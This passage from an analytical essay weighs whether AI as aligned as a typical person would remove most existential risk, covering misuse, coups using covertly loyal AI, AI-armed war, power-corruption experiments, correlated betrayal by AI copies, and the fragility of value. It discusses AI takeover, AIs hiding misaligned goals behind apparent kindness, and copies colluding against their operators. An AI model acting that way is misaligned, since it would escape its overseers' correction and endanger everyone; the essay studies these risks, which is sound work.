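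An AI that simply obeys would increase the risk of misuse. An AI with an ordinary person's conscience should reduce it, because it would refuse to help kill the people in the next town. However, an AI's conscience is easier to change than an employee's, because anyone with a copy of the AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can retrain it.

A conscientious AI might also help an attacker without realising it. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but come across one they do not understand. They ask an AI to explain how it is built, interpret some logs and adapt a piece of code. Each request is acceptable on its own, but together the answers make the attack possible. A helpful human expert could make the same mistake, but an AI can answer far more people than any expert can.

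It is hard to say how often misuse would be catastrophic. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report two early studies in which people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. More recent tests by AI companies suggest models have become more useful for such work. An AGI would by definition be able to help cause massive harm with biological weapons, since groups of very capable people can already do so.

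### Seizure of power by an AI's owners

The people best placed to misuse a powerful AI are those who control it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. A leader who could replace them all with loyal AIs would no longer have to worry about refusals, strikes or civil disobedience.

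The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workers to make the next generation of systems covertly loyal to him. That generation could make its successors loyal to him too, until armies and governments were using such systems. They would seem well behaved until he called on them. *AI-enabled coups* describes the danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

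AIs as willing to refuse orders as an ordinary official would restore the check that dictators face today. That check is not very strong, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A leader planning a coup would also have good reason to choose AIs that do not refuse. Human-level alignment therefore protects people from an AI's owners only if something prevents the owners from removing the AI's willingness to refuse. Inspections for hidden loyalties and security against tampering could help, and they would also make it harder for an AI to take over on its own behalf.

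### Conflict between AI-armed states

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains how AIs that faithfully follow orders could lead to a devastating war. People who run AI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's, so they will probably build AIs that obey them. If nobody stops these AIs from spreading, more and more governments and other groups will have one that can improve itself. Any of these groups could tell its AI to hide, build factories and weapons, and strike before its rivals do.

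The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off at peace. If the dilemma arises only once, nobody can punish an attacker later. Decent leaders would hesitate to risk killing millions of people, so the worst leader would tend to attack first and control what came afterwards.

There are reasons to doubt that this would happen. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. A few governments with similar values might agree to stop AGI from spreading further. A commenter pointed out that if striking first wins so easily, the first government with an AGI should be able to stop anyone else from building one. The essay's author replied that this could still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst government might be the one to do it. After the discussion, the author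 concluded that a handful of AI-armed governments might survive for some time but not indefinitely, and hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would be alarmed enough to agree on a worldwide halt.

An ordinary conscience offers little protection here. Ordinary people fight for their countries, and many believe they are right to do so. An AI as aligned as a typical soldier might refuse to massacre civilians but agree to design weapons, defend a border or disable an enemy's power stations.

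### Harm from many interacting systems

Großmann argues that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. Human values conflict and change, and AIs may themselves change them, so developers have no fixed target. Grace concludes from the same variety in human values that the target is large. Großmann adds that even after someone has chosen a target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in every situation. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful program, whether it has a given alignment property. In experiments, training an AI harder on an imperfect measure of good behaviour first improved its behaviour and then made it worse.

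Großmann also argues that good AIs can have bad effects when they interact with one another and with human institutions. If a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more police. This cycle can get out of control even if every record is accurate. In one study, researchers built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than individual agents did, but behaved less ethically. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of groups shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

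The best reply is that human-level alignment was never meant to come with a guarantee. The mathematical results cover the worst case across an unlimited range of situations, and no bank can prove that its clerk would stay honest in all of them either. Großmann agrees that many uses of AI do not require perfect behaviour, but adds that even rare failures happen often when millions of people use a system, and that they can spread from one AI to another.

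One could also reply that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every social harm. Großmann answers that nobody can tell in advance which small changes will end in catastrophe. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that such a catastrophe is likely. Societies can recover from bad policing or a flood of computer-written applications. But decent people get caught up in bank runs and arms races none of them wanted, and decent AIs could too. Premise 6 therefore depends on a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

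### How much is "most"?

An invented example shows how these remaining risks affect the conclusion. Suppose the total existential risk from AI is 20 per cent, of which 14 percentage points come from AI takeover, 4 from misuse (including seizures of power) and 2 from conflict between states. Suppose also that human-level alignment makes takeover a tenth as likely. In the last column, the AIs are also obedient, which raises the risk of misuse from 4 points to 7.

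| Source of risk (invented figures) | Without human-level alignment | Takeover cut tenfold | Takeover cut tenfold, misuse increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Misuse | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Conflict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **7.4** | **10.4** |
| Fall in total risk | – | 63% | 48% |

Someone who says human-level alignment would "largely remove" the risk might mean the risk of takeover, which falls by 90 per cent in both cases. If they mean that it would remove more than half of the total risk, they are right in the first case and narrowly wrong in the second. If they mean that the world would then be reasonably safe, they are wrong in both, since even 7.4 per cent is more than one chance in fourteen of losing humanity's future.

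The result depends heavily on how much of the total risk comes from takeover. If takeover's share is *s*, and alignment makes takeover ten times less likely without affecting anything else, the total falls by 0.9*s*. The total therefore falls by more than half only if takeover accounts for more than about 56 per cent of it.

Some researchers' estimates are below that level. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated for the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* how likely various causes were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to three scenarios involving misaligned AI. The medians for war and for misuse were each between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for other causes was 20 per cent. The researchers disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers, and some will have changed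 their minds since. In one of the three scenarios, AIs pursue easily measured goals while people gradually lose influence, which could happen without any AI being willing to kill or overthrow anyone.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out Christiano's 2023 estimates, which lead to a similar result. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points, extinction from other causes for 9, and other failures for 15. On these figures, making takeover ten times less likely would reduce the total to about 26 per cent, a fall of 43 per cent. Eliminating takeover entirely would cut the total by slightly less than half. Seven of the 22 points came from cases in which the AIs that people build do not take over, but a takeover happens later, after those AIs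 have built smarter ones. Human-level alignment in the first generation would reduce that part of the risk only if those AIs also made their successors safe.

If takeover makes up nearly all the risk, as MIRI's researchers think, then preventing it would remove most of the risk. But MIRI's researchers reject the argument at an earlier step, because they do not expect developers to produce AIs with reliably good intentions.

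Simple sums like these also leave out connections between the risks. Every future without an AI takeover is still exposed to misuse and war. In the invented example, 86 per cent of futures have no takeover before any reduction in risk, and about 7 per cent of those end in some other catastrophe. If the futures that avoid takeover because of a tenfold cut faced the same danger, the total risk would be about 8.3 per cent instead of 7.4.

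A human coup carried out with AI could also make an AI takeover more likely. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who used AIs to seize a country would have to trust them with the means to do it, and could not easily use other people to control them. Misaligned AIs could then take power for themselves. An AI with enough conscience to refuse to take part in a coup would therefore also reduce the risk of AI takeover, and so do more good than the table shows.

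## Whether ordinary human restraint survives great power and mass copying

Premise 3 is that a typical person's unwillingness to kill or disempower everyone would survive a large increase in power. Critics object that people behave well partly because others can stop them. No person has ever had a superintelligence's power, so nobody knows how someone with an ordinary conscience would use it.

Two laboratory games show that the ability to stop someone can affect how fairly they act. In each, one player proposes how to divide some money with another. In the ultimatum game, the second player can veto the proposal, which leaves both with nothing, while in the dictator game the second player has no say. Proposers divide the money more unequally in the dictator game, according to *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, although not all dictators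 keep everything. People's fairness therefore depends partly, but not entirely, on the other side's veto.

Besides removing the veto, great power might change a person's character, attract people whose characters were already worse, or present a decent person with choices their values never prepared them for.

### The argument from autocracy

In an online debate about AI values, one commenter argued that every autocracy is a test of what a typical human does with massive power, and that the result is nearly always terrible for everyone else. The commenter concluded that a powerful AI would need to be morally far better than a typical human, more like a saint, and that nobody has built such a thing.

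The usual reply is that autocrats are not typical people. Most schemed or fought their way to power, and people unwilling to do that rarely get it. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and a ruthless person is fifty times as likely as anyone else to become an autocrat. About a third of autocrats would then be ruthless, even if power changed nobody. Another commenter went further and argued that pursuing power corrupts people but having it does not. On this view, an ordinary person suddenly given unlimited power would come to care more about others and mostly leave them free.

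Hereditary rulers are a partial test, because they get their position by birth. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and ruled Belgium within the limits of a constitution. From 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State, where no parliament could restrain him, and his agents used killing and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. Juan Carlos of Spain, whom the dictator Franco chose as his successor, took over great powers in 1975 and used them to help bring in democracy. Both cases are imperfect evidence, because Leopold had spent years trying to acquire a colony and Juan Carlos might have lost his throne if he had tried to rule as Franco did. Still, Leopold's record suggests that the same man can behave very differently where nobody can stop him.

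No ruler has had anything like the power of a superintelligence. A dictator who could replace everyone with loyal AIs would have no practical reason to keep anyone alive. But he would also have less to fear, and dictators commit many of their crimes out of fear of rivals. We can't tell from history which change would matter more.

### What experiments find

It is hard to tell from real organisations whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by appointing the leaders and giving them real control over other people's money.

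In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice about how to pay followers in the same room. A leader with one follower and three options could keep the default payments of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' payments by 180. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose an option that enriched the leader but made the group poorer.

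| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were twice as likely to make a selfish choice as the least powerful. But their incentives also changed with their power. The fourth option was worth three times as much to the leader as the third, and a leader with three followers spread the same total loss over three people, so each lost less. Leaders may have been responding to these incentives rather than to a feeling of power. This distinction hardly matters for judging a powerful AI, because it would also have more to gain as its power grew.

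The second experiment tested whether people would break a norm they had endorsed themselves. Before appointing any leaders, Bendahan and colleagues asked 270 participants what a responsible leader should do, and told them the results. Only about 3 per cent had chosen the antisocial option. Of the 240 people in the final sample, 168 acted as leaders over fifteen rounds. Seventy-two of the leaders received extra power twice, first as more followers and then as a more lucrative antisocial option. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. An employer looking for trustworthy people would probably have chosen the leaders who scored as more honest on a personality test. Those leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

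Mead (2018) examined narcissism as a possible explanation for the misuse of power, while noting that not everyone misuses it. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told 206 people that they had scored best for leadership, then made half of them "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The others had equal control. The researchers concluded that power makes people more narcissistic, which makes them more corrupt.

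*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) found more support for the view that the wrong people seek power. Across five studies with 1,366 people, a dominant personality, meaning one that is forceful and aggressive in pursuit of advantage, predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did. In one study, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. The program always produced a total of 12, and participants needed 14 to qualify for better-paid work, so anyone who claimed 14 or more was lying. About 35 per cent lied. People in powerful jobs were more likely to lie, but they were also more dominant, and once Kim and Guinote allowed for dominance, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant. Another study randomly assigned 141 students to be managers or assistants, and the managers were slightly less inclined to excuse dishonesty.

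These results are less decisive than they seem. Controlling for dominance reduced the estimated effect of a powerful job on lying by only about a sixth, and a survey of 664 people about breaking Covid-19 rules found a similarly small reduction. The powerful employees in the die study were only a little more dominant than the others, averaging 3.50 against 3.18 on a seven-point scale. Becoming a dictator presumably favours dominant people much more strongly than promotion to middle management does.

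Some experiments find no corrupting effect. *When those who know do share* reports no good evidence that power makes people keep useful information to themselves. The results are probably mixed because power amplifies motives people already have. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of the research, says that power makes self-focused goals more likely to produce selfish behaviour. Kim and Guinote cite a similar finding in which students who mainly wanted their fair share used power selfishly, while students willing to benefit others did not.

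This evidence suggests that power makes many people somewhat more selfish, and that ambitious people make the effect look larger than it is. But the experiments involved small sums and very little power, and someone who takes a few dollars from a stranger may still refuse to kill.

An AI might escape some of these effects. Developers can freeze its weights, so years in office need not change its character as they might change a president's. However, the first of the Swiss experiments took only about fifteen minutes, hardly long enough to change anyone's character, so an AI that closely copied human psychology might respond to power the same way as soon as it noticed it had some.

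### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

If the people who seize power are worse than average, an AI takeover might be preferable to a human one. Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards this conclusion in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person, and he expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and they still often profit from it during their lives. AI developers mostly reward systems for seeming kind and helpful, and they can watch an AI much more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson relies partly on how kind current AIs seem, and people dispute how much that kindness means.

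But the average person would not take over the world, and the average AI might not either, so Davidson compares the average human who would seize power with the average AI that would. This can reverse the ranking, because we know much less about what future AIs will value.

Suppose we score how good agents' values are, and the scores are normally distributed. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that only agents scoring below −2 seize power. About 2 per cent of people score below −2, and their average score is −2.4. About 16 per cent of AIs score below −2, and their average is −3.6. So although AIs have better values on average, those that seize power have worse values, on average, than the people who do.

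Davidson then revises this picture, because he thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but it would be only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. He also doubts that AIs will care about things that make no sense to us, because he thinks humans and AIs tend to learn the same basic concepts.

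The people who would seize power also look much worse than average. They are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). They may also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange values would have no reason to be either. Davidson concedes that a secure ruler with abundant resources would have less reason to mistreat anyone. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could avoid many by taking an AI's advice.

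Several readers objected that this argument works only if alignment is easy. Developers increasingly train AIs by rewarding success at difficult tasks, which might produce unintended goals that bear little relation to human ones. Rewarding kindness would also fail to expose an AI that was only pretending to be kind. Davidson partly agrees. He says future AIs may mostly acquire drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and solving hard problems, and that an AI with those drives might waste large parts of the future if it took over.

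Others argued that a human ruler is less likely than a misaligned AI to cause extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants people to admire or fear him, but an AI with the wrong goals might have no use for people. A human ruler may also change his mind and will eventually die, so the world could recover. Defenders of Davidson's conclusion replied that a ruler with superhuman AI could make himself immortal and might replace most people with AIs whose company he preferred. Both arguments are speculative, since no ruler has ever had superhuman AI.

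The comparison with autocrats is relevant to human-level alignment because AI training can select for traits, just as politics does. Companies want AIs that overcome obstacles and finish the job. If training for success also rewards dominance, developers could start with an ordinary character and end up with an ambitious one. Pointing out that autocrats are unusual people would then not be very reassuring, because the AI would be unusual in the same way.

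### Decent values in unfamiliar conditions

A person could remain kind and still use great power badly. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued in December 2018 that human values may fail in conditions unlike those in which people acquired them.

Machine-learning systems often work well on inputs like those in their training and badly on others, a problem known as *distributional shift*. People can also search for inputs that fool a system, called *adversarial examples*. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that has passed its safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations.

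Dai gave the example of someone playing a computer game on a very powerful machine who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player might wonder whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, whether saving it first would help, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. The player can't rely on instinct to answer these questions. Leaving the game running isn't automatically safe either, because the computer might do far more good if it were used for something else. A typical person with immense power could face many questions as strange as these.

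An obedient AI might make the problem worse while trying to help. It could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. If it searched for whatever its user would most approve of, it might in effect search for the user's blind spots and find a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Rival AIs could do the same deliberately. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage, because they can easily check whether someone has changed their mind, while defenders have to distinguish manipulation from honest discussion.

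One researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other. If a theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people, most people's horror is a good reason to doubt the theory. But instinct and reasoning can also go wrong together, especially when someone wants to believe the conclusion.

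An AI with typical human values would therefore need to be more cautious than a typical person. It would have to recognise when its moral judgements had become unreliable and put off irreversible decisions until it understood them better.

### Ten thousand copies of one character

A company with one useful AI would probably run thousands of copies of it. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a grave betrayal, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If the agents are independent, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 63 per cent, the same as for 10,000 randomly drawn people with those odds. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is only 0.01 per cent, but all 10,000 would betray the company together.

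Both cases average one betrayal. Which case is worse depends on how many traitors it takes to cause a catastrophe, as the table shows.

| Traitors needed | Chance with independent agents | Chance with identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

If one traitor is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus, the independent agents are about 6,300 times as dangerous as the copies. If a catastrophe needs seven or more traitors, the copies are more dangerous, and if it needs ten, they are about 900 times as dangerous. Copying therefore makes sabotage by a single agent less likely but a united takeover of a country more likely, since a takeover would probably need many traitors. If all the copies turned traitor, there would also be no loyal ones left to stop them.

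Human societies mostly resemble the independent case. People differ in upbringing, temperament and loyalty, so any large country has some murderers and spies, but most people do not join them. Many institutions rely on these differences. If two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of turning it wrongly, the chance that both do so is 1 in 100 million. If the officers are copies who decide alike, the chance is still 1 in 10,000, and the second key adds no protection. Using an AI to audit its own copies has the same weakness.

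Errors in people's values can also partly cancel out. If 10,000 people's values each differ from some shared standard by an independent random amount, the error in their average is about a hundredth of a typical individual's error, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Copies of an AI all have the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Human errors are not fully independent either, since propaganda, panic and orders from above can lead millions of people to do wrong at once.

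In practice, copies would not behave exactly alike, because they would have different work and information. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that each copy of a flawed model has a 1 per cent chance of betraying its operators. Each copy's overall chance of betrayal is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one betrayal among 10,000 copies is now about 1 per cent, but if the flaw exists, about 100 copies will betray their operators, and they may be able to work together. A developer who knew only the average rate of betrayal could not distinguish this case from either of the simpler cases.

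Copying gives developers an advantage that no employer of humans has. They can test one copy in thousands of situations and learn something about all the others, and if they find a flaw, they can correct it in every copy. But testing many copies in the same situation reveals little more than testing one. If a flaw appears only when the copies have real power, developers may not find it until all the copies have that power.

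## Whether small errors in an AI's values are fatal

Premise 4 is that modest differences between an AI's values and people's values do not ruin the future. If value is fragile, the premise is false for any AI powerful enough to reshape the world, even one as aligned as a typical human.

An AI could ruin the future by killing everyone, or by leaving people alive in a world worth a tiny fraction of what it might have been. Both are existential catastrophes if the loss is permanent. An AI that cared only slightly about people might spare them, but it might need to share nearly all their values to build a future they would think good.

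### One missing value

The idea that small errors in an AI's values are fatal comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise their morals.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost every human value but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single, perfectly tuned experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but did not care whether they matched anything real, might feel it had found the perfect lover without meeting anyone. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. He claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would be this bad,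 not that losing any value would be.

These examples concern how good the future would be, not whether people survive. The mind without boredom might keep billions of people alive, all reliving the same afternoon. Whether such a world would be worthless is also debatable. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), says he is no fan of machines that feed people pleasant illusions, but he would still give up a lot to get a universe of them instead of a universe of paperclips.

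Yudkowsky considers the objection that his view is parochial, because a galaxy of creatures with alien goals could be wonderful. He agrees that it could, and he hopes for a future full of beings whose pleasures he can't imagine. But he argues that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would lack. He also doubts that every successful mind would develop boredom. Any mind has a practical reason to explore until it finds a good option, but he thinks most would then keep repeating the best one they had found.

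In the discussion under the essay *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. Engineers who lost all 8,000 could rebuild something as good, because they would still know the aim was to win at chess. By this analogy, human values might also be replaceable details serving some deeper aim. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would not have cared what its programmers wanted. The reply is convincing, since people do love music and their friends for their own sake, whatever purpose those feelings served in evolution.

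A bigger weakness is that a value is completely missing in all of Yudkowsky's examples. A face without a nose is badly wrong, as Grace remarks, but programs that learn to draw faces rarely omit the nose.

Yudkowsky now relies less on the fragility thesis. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes little use of it, and he explains why in a comment that Carlsmith quotes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not music and freedom, and he expects much larger errors. But an AI as aligned as a typical human would have only small errors in its values, so anyone who thinks developers could build one still has to address the thesis.

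### Why searching harder could make an error worse

*Extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Ranking ordinary options by slightly wrong values gives mostly the same results as ranking them by the right values. But a superintelligence would search a far larger range of options, including very strange ones, and there the two rankings might differ. If they became completely unrelated, the best option by the wrong values would be no better, on average, by the right values than a random arrangement of matter.

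Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and he says its supporters need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A simple calculation shows why that explanation is needed. Suppose an AI's scores for its options have a correlation of 0.9 with the options' true value, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of a million options, that option's score will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and its true value about 4.4. That is 90 per cent of what the AI would have achieved with perfect scores, and the percentage stays the same however many options it examines.

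Now suppose that one option in a million has only average value but scores 10 because of a quirk in the AI's values. If the AI searches a thousand options, it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such an option, so it will almost always choose well. If it searches ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it, and so do no better than picking at random. Searching harder is therefore dangerous if the highest-scoring options include some that the AI rates highly for bad reasons. Nobody knows how common such options would be for an AI whose values were as close to ours as an ordinary person's.

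### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions an incomplete objective eventually leads to disaster. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing some attributes eventually means reducing others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as resources allow.

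Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises, the total value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

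Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final. They point out that this is not necessarily bad. If the minimum is comfortable, people may lose very little.

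The main theorem gives the conditions under which people can lose without limit. First, the states of the world that are both possible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to total value and total resource use, and the value of each attribute's next unit, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. For any level of value, however terrible, there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually bring the world down to that level. The result does not depend on how the robot optimises or which attributes the person leaves out.

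Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid this result. If the robot leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, any progress on that objective can be real progress. People can also keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, interfere with the revisions or change the world faster than people can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly an AI optimises.

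The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim that a single missing value can be enough for disaster, but it applies only when the objective omits an attribute completely. An ordinary person gives at least a little weight to many things, and the theorem does not cover an AI that gives every attribute some weight but gets the weights wrong.

### Missing values and underweighted values

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between two goods, *x* and *y*. If the goods are like music and sport, where a world with only one of them is poorer but still worth living in, the true value could be √*x* + √*y*. If they are like discoveries and conscious beings to enjoy them, where on Yudkowsky's view neither is worth anything without the other, the true value could be √(*xy*). In both cases the best division is 50 units of each.

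Suppose the AI maximises √*x* + *w*√*y*, where *w* is the weight it gives to *y*. It moves resources between the two goods until an extra unit of either adds the same amount to its score, which happens when *y* = *w*²*x*. If *w* is 0.1, the AI provides 99.01 units of *x* and 0.99 of *y*. If *w* is zero, it provides no *y*. The table shows how much of the best possible value each AI achieves.

| AI | Units of *y* | If true value is √*x* + √*y* | If true value is √(*xy*) |
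|---|---|---|---|
| Gives *y* its proper weight | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Gives *y* a tenth of its proper weight | 0.99 | 77% | 20% |
| Ignores *y* | 0 | 71% | 0% |

Ignoring one good loses less than a third of the value when the goods add up, but all of it when they multiply. In the second case, giving that good even a small weight preserves a fifth of the value. The AI in the last column also wrongly treats goods that multiply as if they added up. An AI that correctly treated them as multiplying, but still gave *y* a tenth of the weight of *x*, would provide about 9 units of *y* and achieve 57 per cent of the best value.

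The contrast is even greater with more goods. If a hundred goods add up in the same way, an AI that ignores one of them loses only 0.5 per cent of the value, and an AI that recognises only one achieves 10 per cent. If all hundred multiply, leaving out one reduces the value to zero. Human values are probably a mixture. Many people would say that a world without consciousness had no value, though most would say that a world without music had only lost some of its value.

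None of these outcomes is worse than an empty world, because neither good can fall below zero. The theorem allows much lower floors. Suppose that *y* can go negative, the way people can poison a lake as well as drain it. Each unit below zero frees one more unit for *x* but subtracts one point from the true value. If the floor is −100, an AI that ignores *y* will push it to the floor and leave a world worth −86, compared with about 14 for the best outcome when the goods add up. The AI that gives *y* a tenth of its proper weight still stops at 0.99 units, because going below zero would lower its own score more than the extra *x* would raise it.

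People survive if they get the minimum they need. If *y* is what keeps them alive and they need half a unit, they survive under the AI that gives *y* a tenth of its proper weight. They would die under an AI that gives it a hundredth, because they would get only about 0.01 units. So people could survive in a world that achieved only 20 per cent of the possible value, and they could die even though the AI gave their survival a little weight.

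### If value is fragile between people

The extremal Goodhart argument also applies to people, since their values differ too. Carlsmith asks how many people would fail by its standard. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live among pleasant illusions. If Yudkowsky is right, a future built to their taste would be almost worthless, and they would be little better than paperclip maximisers.

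Moral theories that agree about daily life can recommend very different things to someone with unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. Both would give to charity and refuse to rob the poor. But Carlsmith observes that, given control of the whole universe, classical utilitarians would aim for endless bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty universe. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which state of mind is most pleasant, and each might think the other had wasted the universe. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can't trust yourself tomorrow, because a book you read tonight might slightly change your values. Carlsmith uses this view to show where the assumptions lead when applied without limits, and doesn't attribute it to anyone.

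One reply is that people share more than their stated values suggest. They have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, and many of their disagreements might disappear if they knew more and thought longer. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter worried that a future built on human morals in general could still horrify him. Someone replied that he might not stay horrified for long, and that no human brain can judge a whole future.

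Carlsmith calls this kind of agreement a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares has described future AIs as having many conflicting drives, with final goals that will depend on how they resolve the conflicts, and Carlsmith thinks the same is true of people. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values, and that applies to people too. Many human values are also selfish or partial. If Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, they could think in the same way and still want different futures.

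If people would converge, an AI might converge with them. Carlsmith suggests in a 2025 appendix that the characters of current AIs may not be far outside the human range, and that developers could perhaps bring them closer to some ideals of virtue than many people are. But he accepts that AIs differ psychologically from people much more than people differ from one another, so the small differences between people might be harmless even if the differences between people and AIs are not. In that case, an AI that really was as aligned as a typical human would differ from people only in harmless ways, but one that only appeared to be that aligned might differ in harmful ones.

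In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that if training or natural selection tells us almost nothing about what a mind will later want, we should fear our own descendants as much as AIs, since culture and selection will change them too. When some people replied that AI values may change faster, he answered that culture also changes people quickly, and that he saw no reason to measure the speed by the clock instead of by how much the creatures involved experience. A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's design will ruin it, but an engineer's deliberate changes need not.

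The engine comparison explains why guided change is safer than drift. But human values have changed greatly over the centuries without anyone designing the changes, and most of us approve of the result, although our ancestors might not have.

Carlsmith thinks a large part of the problem is that the argument imagines one agent with total power. When power is divided, people rarely have to face what their neighbours would do as dictators. A commenter on his essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who have different values and reduces each person's share of power, but doubted that anyone would be better off, even by selfish standards, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

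Carlsmith says he has not seen a very strong explanation of why a balance of power would make value less fragile. The two-goods example suggests one. Suppose one AI cares only about *x*, another cares only about *y*, and each controls 50 units. They will produce 50 units of each good, which is the best possible result even when total value is the product of the two. If either AI controlled everything, it would produce only one good and the product would be zero. But if both AIs ignored *y*, sharing power would achieve nothing. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks. A balance of power therefore helps if each important value has somebody powerful who cares about it.

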